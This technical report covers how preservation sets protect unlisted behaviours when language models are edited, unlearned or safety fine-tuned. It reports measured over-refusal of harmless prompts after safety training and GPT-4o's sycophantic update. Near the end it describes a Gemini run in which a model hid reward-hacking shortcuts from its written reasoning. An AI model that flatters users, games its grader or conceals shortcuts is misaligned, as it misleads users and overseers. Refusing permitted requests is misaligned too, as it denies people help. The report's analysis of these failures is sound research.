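# Choosing preservation sets when editing models so that unlisted behaviors survive

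## What is a preservation set, and why can it not list everything?

A large language model computes its answers from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and developers often change them afterwards to correct a fact, remove a body of knowledge or make the model refuse harmful requests. Each deliberate change is called an intervention. Because all of a model's behaviors depend on the same weights, a change meant for one can disturb others. Developers therefore keep a preservation set, a collection of reference inputs on which the changed model must behave as the original did.

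Fact editing replaces a single piece of knowledge. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump. The First Lady has to change too, but the country's capital, currency and language should stay the same. Facts that should stay the same make up the preservation set. Unlearning removes knowledge, often for privacy or copyright reasons. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a model forget the Challenger disaster, but it should still know what year the shuttle first flew. Unlearning researchers call the examples to remove the "forget set" and the preservation set the "retain set". Safety fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of acceptable conduct. It might teach the model to decline to write a threatening letter, but it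 should not change how the model writes letters of complaint.

As defined in *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), editing and unlearning differ only in how they change the target. Editing requires a particular new answer, while unlearning requires anything except the old one. Both also require the new model's output to equal the old model's on every other input. This requirement is difficult because "every other input" includes whatever anyone might type, a range that Peleg and colleagues describe as only implicitly defined. Even the narrower collection of all the original training data minus the forget set is often unavailable, which *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) attributes to limits on storage, privacy and access. Developers therefore work with a finite sample, and any behavior of the model that the sample doesn't represent is unlisted.

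### The problem in symbols

Write θ₀ for the original weights, θ for the new ones and x₁, …, xₙ for the reference inputs. The developer wants the target behavior to change, subject to

D(θ₀, θ; xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n,

where D measures how far the two models' outputs differ on an input and ε is a tolerance that the developer chooses. An unwanted difference on any one behavior, listed or not, is damage.

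The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. For two such sets of probabilities p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)),

with the sum running over all tokens t. Suppose the original model, asked for the capital of France, gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, and the changed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the divergence is about 0.23; identical outputs would give zero. Swap the two models in the formula and it comes to 0.31, so a tolerance of 0.25 accepts or rejects the same change depending on the order. Both orders are in use. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, put the original model first, while Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, put it second.

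Published methods tend to replace the separate limit for every i with an average. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, minimize a measure of how much the model remembers of the material to be forgotten, while holding the average loss on the retain set below a threshold, such as a fixed percentage above its starting value. Chen and colleagues instead fix how weak each piece of target knowledge must become, then look for the model with the smallest average divergence from the original on a fixed set of other contexts. An average is easier to optimize than n separate limits, but it guarantees much less, as the last part of this section explains.

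### Four uses of the set

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. Developers most often use a preservation set to compute a penalty, a second loss that they add to the first with a weighting factor λ. One version is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a recorded answer. The other is the KL divergence from the original model, which needs no recorded answer because it compares the model's output with the original model's. Peleg and colleagues found that methods trained on retain answers lost more retained knowledge than methods that matched the original model's outputs. On one training set for the Challenger topic, the model got 51 percent of retain questions right before unlearning, 24 to 41 percent after the three methods trained on answers, and 46 to 47 percent after the three that matched outputs.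 The methods also differ in how they make the model forget, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

A penalty does not directly control how much performance the model loses. Entesari and colleagues add that a cross-entropy penalty keeps pushing the retain loss below its starting point, which preservation does not require and which can overfit the model to the retain set. Their algorithm adjusts λ during training, raising it while the retain loss exceeds the threshold and letting it fall toward zero otherwise.

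The second use is replay, in which the developer mixes reference examples into the new training data so that the model keeps training on them. With a cross-entropy penalty, the two uses are nearly the same, though replay more visibly takes room from the new material. In an experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026), a model learned medical questions from 256 examples. Replacing 59 of them with stored examples of older tasks reduced the worst loss on other tasks from 1.56 to 0.88 percentage points, but it also reduced the medical gain from 1.17 points to 0.98. Some of that protection may come from training less on medicine.

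A developer can also restrict the weight change itself, for example by using gradients. The gradient of the loss on an input contains one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients on small reference datasets and subtracts the component along those gradients from every safety update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues call replay and KL penalties soft constraints because neither removes the interfering part of an update. Null-space projection restricts fact edits in a related way, allowing only weight changes that leave the outputs on the reference inputs unchanged.

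Finally, the set can serve as a release test, which does not affect training and only determines whether the edited model is released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a bad update that passed such a test. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. Results generally looked good on stored evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in a trial with a small number of users. But the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published behavior guidelines explicitly discouraged this tendency, called sycophancy, but no release evaluation tracked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results instead and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout.

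### Why a model can pass and still change

Call the weight change Δ, a list as long as the gradient. For a small change, the loss on an input x moves by approximately

⟨g(x), Δ⟩,

the inner product of its gradient g(x) with Δ: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Sun and colleagues build their method on this first-order approximation. If the inner product is zero, the two lists are orthogonal and the loss on x stays put.

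Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss on a listed input has the gradient (1, 0), so it responds only to the first weight. The intervention changes the weights by (0, 0.5). The loss on the listed input changes by 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0, so the model passes. But the loss on an unlisted input with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The loss on another unlisted input, with the gradient (2, 0), does not change, because its gradient points the same way as the listed input's.

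The same holds for a full-size model. Each listed loss rules out at most one direction of change, so in a model with seven billion weights, a thousand listed losses leave at least 6,999,999,000 independent directions open. Most of these do no harm, because an intervention moves the weights along only one path. The protection of an unlisted behavior depends on how much of its gradient can be reproduced by combining the listed gradients. Let r be the part that cannot be reproduced. When Δ is orthogonal to every listed gradient, the change on the unlisted behavior is ⟨r, Δ⟩, which is at most the length of r times the length of Δ. The behavior is therefore protected without being listed if r is short, but if r is long, the change depends on the direction of Δ.

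Which other behaviors an edit changes depends on the training examples. One step of ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient of the training example, so the effect on any other input is proportional to the inner product of that gradient and the other input's gradient. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the full formula for language models in a study of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. By that formula, training a model to refuse a harmful question also shifts its answer to a harmless one if the gradients for the two questions have a nonzero inner product.

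All this applies only to small steps, because gradients change as the weights move. Sun and colleagues measured how quickly the protection weakens. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, their original model scored 3.33 percent, and plain safety training cut that to 1.57. The score was 3.35 when reference gradients were recomputed every five steps, but 1.50 when they were computed only once, which is no better than no protection. The scores are all low, so the differences rest on few questions, but their direction matches the theory. Sun and colleagues state that they offer no global guarantee.

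A KL penalty does not affect the first step of an edit, because the divergence from the original model starts at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. The divergence then grows roughly as ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the outputs on the reference inputs are to each direction of weight change. The penalty still does not discourage changes in directions to which those outputs are insensitive.

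To find out which behaviors a set leaves exposed, a developer would ideally compare gradients across a large pool of inputs, but each gradient contains seven billion numbers, too many to store for every input. Developers can instead represent each behavior with a feature vector, a shorter list of numbers. This can be a compressed gradient or an embedding, which a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, use embeddings to select the retained examples closest to the forget set, reasoning that these are the most vulnerable to excessive forgetting. This is a sensible guess, but prompts with similar meanings do not necessarily depend on the same weights.

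### What ought to stay the same

So far this report has treated the old output as correct for everything outside the target, but often it is not. In the presidential edit, the answer about the First Lady must also change, while the answer about the capital must stay the same. But nobody has decided what the edited model should say about the cabinet or next year's trade policy. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists this among twelve open problems in the field, noting that developers want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences. Including an undecided behavior in the preservation set locks in the old answer, while omitting it leaves the answer to whatever training happens to produce.

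The difficulty is subtler in unlearning. Cong and colleagues describe the ideal result as the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Some of the original model's probability for an answer to an innocent prompt may have come from the forget set. In that case, holding the answer fixed preserves a trace of what unlearning was meant to remove. They also point out that the forget and retain data sparsely sample a much larger space of possible questions, so it is hard to infer from the examples what should change and what should stay.

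The original model also makes plain mistakes. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Peleg and colleagues started from answered only 51.1 percent of their Challenger retain questions correctly, so a perfect copy of its behavior would repeat its errors on the rest. Training on correct answers instead would fix some of these errors, but it would be a second intervention with its own side effects.

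### Average damage and worst-case damage

Suppose a preservation set has a thousand inputs and the developer limits the average KL divergence to 0.01. The edited model can meet that limit with no change on 999 inputs and a divergence of 10 on the last. If the original model was nearly certain of its answer to that last input, the answer's probability can fall to about one in 22,000. A limit on average loss is even looser, because improvements on some inputs can offset damage on others.

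Cho and colleagues saw such offsetting after one medical update. On four other tasks, 3.56 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points and the losses did not show. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the two kinds of change separately for this reason, with a correction for lucky guesses. Averages across tasks hide damage too. When Cho and colleagues trained a smaller model on another task, at one of the higher learning rates they tried, accuracy on the four other tasks fell by 3.03 points on average and by 19.63 on the worst of them.

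Even a limit on the worst listed input covers only the inputs in the set. New examples of a listed kind are the easier case, and developers can check them by holding some back. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) splits its evaluation examples into two parts, sets a tolerance on one and imposes a separate condition on the other. If the split is random, both parts contain the same kinds of behavior, so the check does not test any other kinds. Sun and colleagues' results show how little protection can carry over to unlisted kinds. When they protected only a gradient from helpfulness data, the score on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers recovered to 88.74 percent, almost its original level, while SimpleQA rose only from 1.57 to 1.94. Adding a second gradient from truthfulness data brought SimpleQA back to 3.35.

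A broader set does seem to help preserve kinds of behavior that nobody listed. In another of Cho and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on four tasks outside the set fell by 4.34 points without replay and by 3.99 with replay from a single task, but rose by 0.86 with replay from four tasks. However, the outside tasks were fairly similar to the replayed ones, since both groups included arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice science questions. Tone, default manners and robustness to odd phrasing have less in common with the replayed tasks. *CapTrack* (2026), which measured forgetting after further training on legal and medical material, found that robustness and default behaviors declined most, and that tests of general knowledge captured only part of the loss.

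## What does safety fine-tuning damage that it was not meant to touch?

After safety fine-tuning, a model may score lower on a mathematics test because it has lost ability, because it now refuses harmless questions, or because it writes in a new way that the grading method penalizes. The right examples for a preservation set depend on the cause. Worked problems might preserve mathematical ability, but they would do little to stop the model from giving a warning about violence when a user asks how to kill a stuck computer process.

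### The alignment tax in early models

Researchers first studied these losses under the name "alignment tax", meaning the general ability a model loses when it is made to behave better. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trace the first study to Askell, Bai and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell's team put a long prompt of exemplary conversations before each question, then trained models to behave as if the prompt were always there. This made small models worse on programming tests, but large ones lost little or nothing.

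The damage was easier to see in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Human raters compared answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage; and on French-to-English translation.

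To repair the losses, the team mixed in pretraining gradients, so that each update also included some next-word prediction on the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on. That text served as a very broad preservation set, used for replay. It reduced the losses on all of these tests and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's original score, but DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's scores. The training already included a KL penalty for departing from the starting model, and even a much heavier penalty did not fully restore DROP and SQuAD scores. One likely reason is that the penalty compared the two models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which were requests from OpenAI's users. Few of these would have resembled a reading test.

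OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during post-training, the stage that includes safety training. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it rates as 80 percent likely are right. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The average score across a range of exams rose slightly, from 73.7 percent to 74.0 percent, so a developer who used only those exams as a release test would have missed the damage to calibration.

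These interventions aimed at helpfulness as well as safety, so they can't show how much of the damage came from the safety part.

### Reasoning scores after safety training

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, allow a cleaner experiment because a researcher can take a finished model and add only safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Tax* with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of a set of dangerous questions. They trained all of its weights in five passes over 1,000 safety examples, with no other data. They ran the experiment once with each of two datasets: DirectRefusal, which puts a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning written by another model.

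DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but it also cut the average score on three reasoning tests from 63.4 to 32.5. Qwen-32B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model that s1.1's developers started from, scored 40.8, so ten minutes of safety training left s1.1 worse on these tests than the model was before its reasoning training. SafeChain did less damage, leaving the average at 56.3, but the model still answered 30.8 percent of the dangerous questions harmfully. One of the three tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so its drop from 40 to 30 percent under SafeChain amounts to three problems. MATH500, which has 500 problems, shows the same contrast more reliably, with the score falling from 91.6 to 48.8 under DirectRefusal and to 87.4 under SafeChain.

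Some of the drop in scores may reflect a change of habit rather than a lost ability. A thousand examples of brief, fixed reasoning could teach a model to reason briefly about everything, including mathematics, which would lower its score even if it still knew how to solve the problems. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and harmfulness, which can't separate the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built on the same chat model, using GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. DirectRefusal cut the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.6 to 40.4 and that of LIMO from 49.5 to 34.9. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point. They suspect the loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled what the model would have written anyway. But it also became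 only a little safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

If a mismatch between the examples and the model causes the damage, rewriting the examples in the model's own words should reduce it. Xie and colleagues tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model. They prompted the model to restate the reasoning and answer in each safety example, then trained it on the restated version. They kept the original if the restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or turned into commentary on the task. They used three datasets: DirectRefusal; R1-ACT, whose examples all follow the same three-step assessment of harm; and *STAR-1* (2025), whose 1,000 examples contain reasoning based on written safety policies. The training loss covered only these examples and included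 no penalty for departing from the original model.

The table gives Xie and colleagues' results in percent. The reasoning average covers four tests, including MMLU-Pro, which also has its own column. The safety average is the share of safe answers across three other tests.

| Training data | Reasoning average | MMLU-Pro | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.8 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
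| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 11.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 20.1 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 4.3 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 18.9 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 7.6 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered 30 points with DirectRefusal and 21 with R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety. This fits the gradient account of the damage. Training on an example to which the model already gives a high probability tends to produce a small gradient, and smaller weight changes do less harm to everything else. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning fell as they added more of the original safety data and recovered as they raised the share of rewritten data.

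With STAR-1, however, rewriting gained only 3 points. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT are the two datasets whose examples repeat a fixed pattern, so part of the benefit may come from breaking up that pattern rather than from matching the model's own style. The tests also stopped every answer at 5,000 tokens, so a model that had begun to reason for longer could lose points without losing any ability.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as J(θ₀) − J(θ) when that number is positive and zero otherwise, where J(θ) is the reasoning performance of a model with weights θ. When J is an average over several tests, it can hide damage on one of them. With STAR-1, rewriting raised the average while the MMLU-Pro score dropped from 11.0 to 7.6. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Safety averages can also hide harmful behavior. After training on R1-ACT, the model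 gave safe answers 98.4 percent of the time on three tests, but 40 percent of its answers were harmful on BeaverTails, the source of Huang's dangerous questions.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal needs its own tests, because a model can keep all its reasoning ability and still refuse harmless requests. The most common test is XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) reports results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Before safety training, it refused 1.6 percent of the harmless prompts. It refused 41.2 percent after training with SafePATH, a method that teaches a model to open its reasoning with a short phrase about safety, and 36.4 percent after training on STAR-1.

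*STAR-S* (2026), which compares several kinds of safety training on a 14-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family, found a much smaller effect with the same STAR-1 data. The table shows both sets of results.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 1.6% |
| | | STAR-1 | 36.4% |
| | | SafePATH | 41.2% |
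| *STAR-S* | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | None | 10.4% |
| | | STAR-S | 9.6% |
| | | STAR-1 | 14.4% |
| | | RealSafe-R1 | 18.8% |

STAR-1 added 87 refusals in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one. Model size may explain the difference, but so may the details of training and how each team defined a refusal. The models' refusal rates already differed by a factor of six before safety training, which suggests that the two teams' percentages are not directly comparable. Within each study, though, the choice of safety data or method changed the result considerably. STAR-S, which trains a model on its own reasoning about safety rules, left the number of refusals roughly unchanged. Results were similar on OKTest, a second test of harmless requests, where the model refused 15.3 percent before training, 13.7 percent after STAR-S and 24.7 percent after RealSafe-R1.

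The prompts in these tests are deliberately difficult, so a 41 percent refusal rate on XSTest doesn't mean that a model would refuse 41 percent of ordinary requests. The counting method can also miss refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that its safety system, SafeMoE-XL, refused 1.86 percent of 913 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, compared with 1.33 percent for the base model, Mistral-7B, a difference of about five prompts. But the count includes only responses that open with something like a standard refusal phrase, so it would miss any that changed the subject or gave a vague answer.

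STAR-1 itself reported the over-refusal and tried to fix it with more data. It used GPT-4o to turn the 1,000 harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and kept the 915 that passed a filter. Adding these examples to the training raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the models did not refuse from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, averaged over two models, which still left more than a fifth refused. The 915 examples resemble a preservation set, but their answers come from DeepSeek-R1 and not from the model being trained, so they teach acceptable answers instead of preserving the model's old ones. They were also written after the damage was found, to match the kind of question that had revealed it.

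### Changes in manner and format

Accuracy and refusal tests reveal little about whether a model has become terse, stopped using tables or lost track of what it agreed to earlier in a conversation. *CapTrack* covers these behaviors by sorting what it tests into three groups. CAN is what a model can do with an ideal prompt, and includes knowledge, reasoning and robustness to rephrasing or a change of language. WILL is what it does by default, such as how readily it answers, how much it covers and how long its responses are. HOW is how reliably it follows instructions, for example by keeping to a required format, using software tools correctly or citing the right source. The suite draws about 19,300 test items from 28 existing benchmarks and reports each result as a percentage change from the original model.

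CapTrack tested seven models of up to 80 billion parameters after further training on legal or medical material. None of this was safety fine-tuning, so the results can only suggest where safety training might do damage. Default behaviors (in the WILL category) and robustness (in CAN) declined most, while HOW was comparatively stable. After supervised training on example answers, Gemma models wrote 39 percent less and Llama models 36 percent less, and both used formatting such as bullets and tables over 40 percent less often. Llama's multilingual robustness fell by up to 29 percent. The length of Qwen models' answers changed little, and their main weakness was also in other languages. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 percent on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 percent on a test of instruction following but lost 16.4 percent in multilingual robustness.

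Shorter answers are not always damage. A law firm may prefer them, and CapTrack notes that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. A developer building a preservation set therefore has to decide which habits to keep before scoring a comparison with the old model as a pass or a failure.

CapTrack also found that training on legal data made models refuse more requests that left out some necessary detail. Gemma's rate of compliance with these requests fell by 55 percent and Llama's by 17.5 percent. A rise in refusals after safety training therefore need not come from the safety content of the examples. Any training that narrows the range of requests a model treats as normal might cause it.

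In a controlled comparison, supervised training on example answers caused an average drift of 12.7 percent, while direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, caused 2.7 percent. The large drifts under supervised training appeared even though half of the 60,000 examples were general rather than legal or medical. When the team removed the general half, or trained on general data alone, some capabilities held up better and others worse. However, the general examples were new training material, and nothing in the training required the model to answer them as it had before.

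### Can developers avoid the tax?

Huang and colleagues concluded that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. But SafeChain had reported that its data could make a model safer and also improve its reasoning on some tests.

Later evidence supports the view that the size of the tax depends on the data and the method. The same 7-billion-parameter model lost 39 points of reasoning with DirectRefusal and 9 with a reworded copy. STAR-S did not increase refusals on XSTest, while RealSafe-R1 nearly doubled them in the same model. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten safety examples can produce effective refusals, which suggests that many safety datasets change the weights more than necessary. Other remedies, such as averaging the old and new weights or training a model on its own outputs, also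 suggest that the size of the tax depends on how the model is trained.

Although the loss can be reduced, every run in Xie and colleagues' main comparison still ended at least 9 points below the original model. Some methods do eliminate the loss on the tests their developers chose. Sun and colleagues' gradient protection, for example, restored the original SimpleQA score. This shows that safety training doesn't always have to lower that score, but not that the training left everything else unchanged, because the developers chose both the protection and the tests with known losses in mind. On present evidence, developers can avoid most of the loss on behaviors they measure, but nobody has shown that this holds for other behaviors.

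Few of these experiments could have shown this, because few had a declared preservation set. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, and Xie and colleagues' loss had no term to hold other behavior in place. The nearest equivalents are InstructGPT's pretraining text and STAR-1's harmless requests, but training on them did not require the model to keep its old outputs. Xie and colleagues also describe RPSA, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning, as judged by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The inputs used to compute that matrix act as an undeclared preservation set.

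Nobody tried to protect s1.1-32B's reasoning when it lost half of its reasoning score, so we can't tell from that result whether a thousand mathematics problems in a preservation set would have prevented the loss. We can tell even less about whether those problems would also have protected the model's tone or its French. To find out, researchers would need to run the same safety training with and without a stated preservation set, then test behaviors both inside and outside it. Sun and colleagues come closest to this, and they found that a reference gradient from helpfulness data did almost nothing for factual accuracy.

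Researchers who study the safety tax mostly test reasoning, because that is where they expect to find it. This biases the published results toward damage that someone already suspected, so they are less informative about damage nobody expected.

### The GPT-4o update

Release tests at large companies are closer to a declared preservation set, since the companies decide in advance what a new version has to do well. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes one such set in some detail. The update was one of a series of general updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, not safety fine-tuning. It combined several changes that OpenAI had first tested separately, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data.

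One change added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that memory made the effect worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial alone. To a first approximation, the effects of several small weight changes on one behavior add up, so changes that each make a model slightly more agreeable can pass testing individually but fail when combined.

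The update passed both the stored evaluations and the small user trial, but the trial was poorly suited to catching the fault. In the trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company had just added the same kind of rating to the training, and a user who enjoys flattery will rate it well in both places. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial lacked the right signals.

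Besides lacking a sycophancy evaluation, OpenAI's release process did not include its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users' feelings. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while evaluations of hallucination and deception were used mainly to track progress. The expert testers who talk to each new model before release did not have sycophancy on their list of things to check either. Some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style, which in hindsight was probably the same problem.

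The release tests missed the behavior, but it became apparent within days of actual use. Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the behavior until the company could restore the previous version.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems of personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. The second change matters more for unlisted behaviors. A sycophancy test helps prevent a repeat of this failure, whereas a tester who senses that something is off can notice a failure that no test covers. But that sense is hard to calibrate, and a company that blocked every release over it would release very little. OpenAI wrote that it can't predict every issue and that its evaluations won't catch everything.

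### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

The second developer case was a training accident that did not involve safety fine-tuning. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Developers often look for reward hacking in the model's written reasoning, where the model may state that it is about to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to that written reasoning as well.

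Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

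After Google stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This supports the conclusion that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence is limited to a small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect could differ in size elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

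The model's written account of its work became a less accurate description of what it did. A developer who checked only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and judged the run a success. A preservation set of prompts and final answers would also have missed the change, because the final answer can be the same whether the model discloses a shortcut or hides it. Google found the damage by examining the solutions and the reasoning separately, then comparing them.

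## Do constraints on fact edits protect behaviors outside the reference data?

Fact-editing methods express their preservation requirement as an equation about a weight matrix. The equation shows exactly what the reference data protects, and experiments can test whether behaviors outside that data are also protected.

### Fitting a new fact

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, contains a feed-forward network that ends in a weight matrix W. This matrix turns one list of numbers, the key k, into another, the value v = Wk. Locate-then-edit methods find the layers where the model seems to store facts, then treat each fact as a key-value pair. For "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", the key is the input to W when the model processes the country's name, and the value encodes the answer. To change the answer from Boris Johnson to Keir Starmer, the editor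 searches for a value that makes the model give the new name, then changes W so that the same key produces that value.

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, does this for many facts at once. It chooses the weight change Δ, now a matrix, that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of V₁ are the values they should produce. K₀ holds the reference keys, V₀ = WK₀ holds the values the original model gives them, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The first term measures the error on the new facts. The second equals λ‖ΔK₀‖², so it measures how much the edit changes the values for the reference keys.

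Write R = V₁ − WK₁ for the correction that the new facts need. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, and therefore

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

Researchers usually collect K₀ by running the model on Wikipedia text, commonly 100,000 random samples according to *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This text affects the edit only through K₀K₀ᵀ, a square matrix that records how strongly the reference keys point in each direction. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta that most of these experiments use, each key has 14,336 entries, so the matrix has 14,336 rows. The constraint protects an unlisted behavior to the extent that the behavior's keys point in the same directions as keys from the Wikipedia text.

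### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

A large λ in MEMIT's penalty protects the reference keys but makes the edit store the new facts less accurately. Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit (2025) to avoid this tradeoff by allowing only weight changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, which means every row of Δ must be orthogonal to every reference key.

K₀ has too many columns to handle directly, but ΔK₀ = 0 holds exactly when ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, so AlphaEdit works with the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. It splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a number that gives the total squared length of the reference keys along it. If the number is zero, no reference key has a component in that direction. Let the columns of U be the directions whose number is zero. The matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of any key that lies along those directions and removes the rest, so PK₀ = 0.

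The editor then replaces Δ with ΔP. Since ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ, the preservation term vanishes, and only the fit to the new facts remains. With a small stabilizing term λ₂, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + λ₂I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

Constraining an edit to protect reference data can increase the damage to an unlisted behavior. Suppose a layer has two-number keys and one-number values, the reference key is (1, 0), and the edit must raise the value of the key (0.6, 0.8) by 1. The smallest weight change that does so is (0.6, 0.8), which also shifts the reference value by 0.6. Projection prevents that shift by setting the first entry of the weight change to zero, but the second entry must then grow to 1.25 to achieve the edit. As a result, the value of an unlisted key (0, 1) shifts by 1.25, compared with 0.8 under the unprotected edit. Unlisted keys that point in nearly the same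 direction as the reference key still benefit from the constraint.

### Leakage over thousands of edits

The guarantee for the reference keys also fails in practice. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so the reference keys use every direction at least slightly. The exact null space then contains only the zero matrix, and no edit is possible. AlphaEdit avoids this by treating a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below a threshold such as 0.02. As a result, PK₀ is small but not zero, and each edit slightly changes the reference outputs.

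The BetaEdit experiments measured this leakage as the length of (Δ₁ + … + Δ_T)K₀ after T edits. They applied 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false new facts. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over these edits and was often larger than that of MEMIT, which does not impose an exact constraint.

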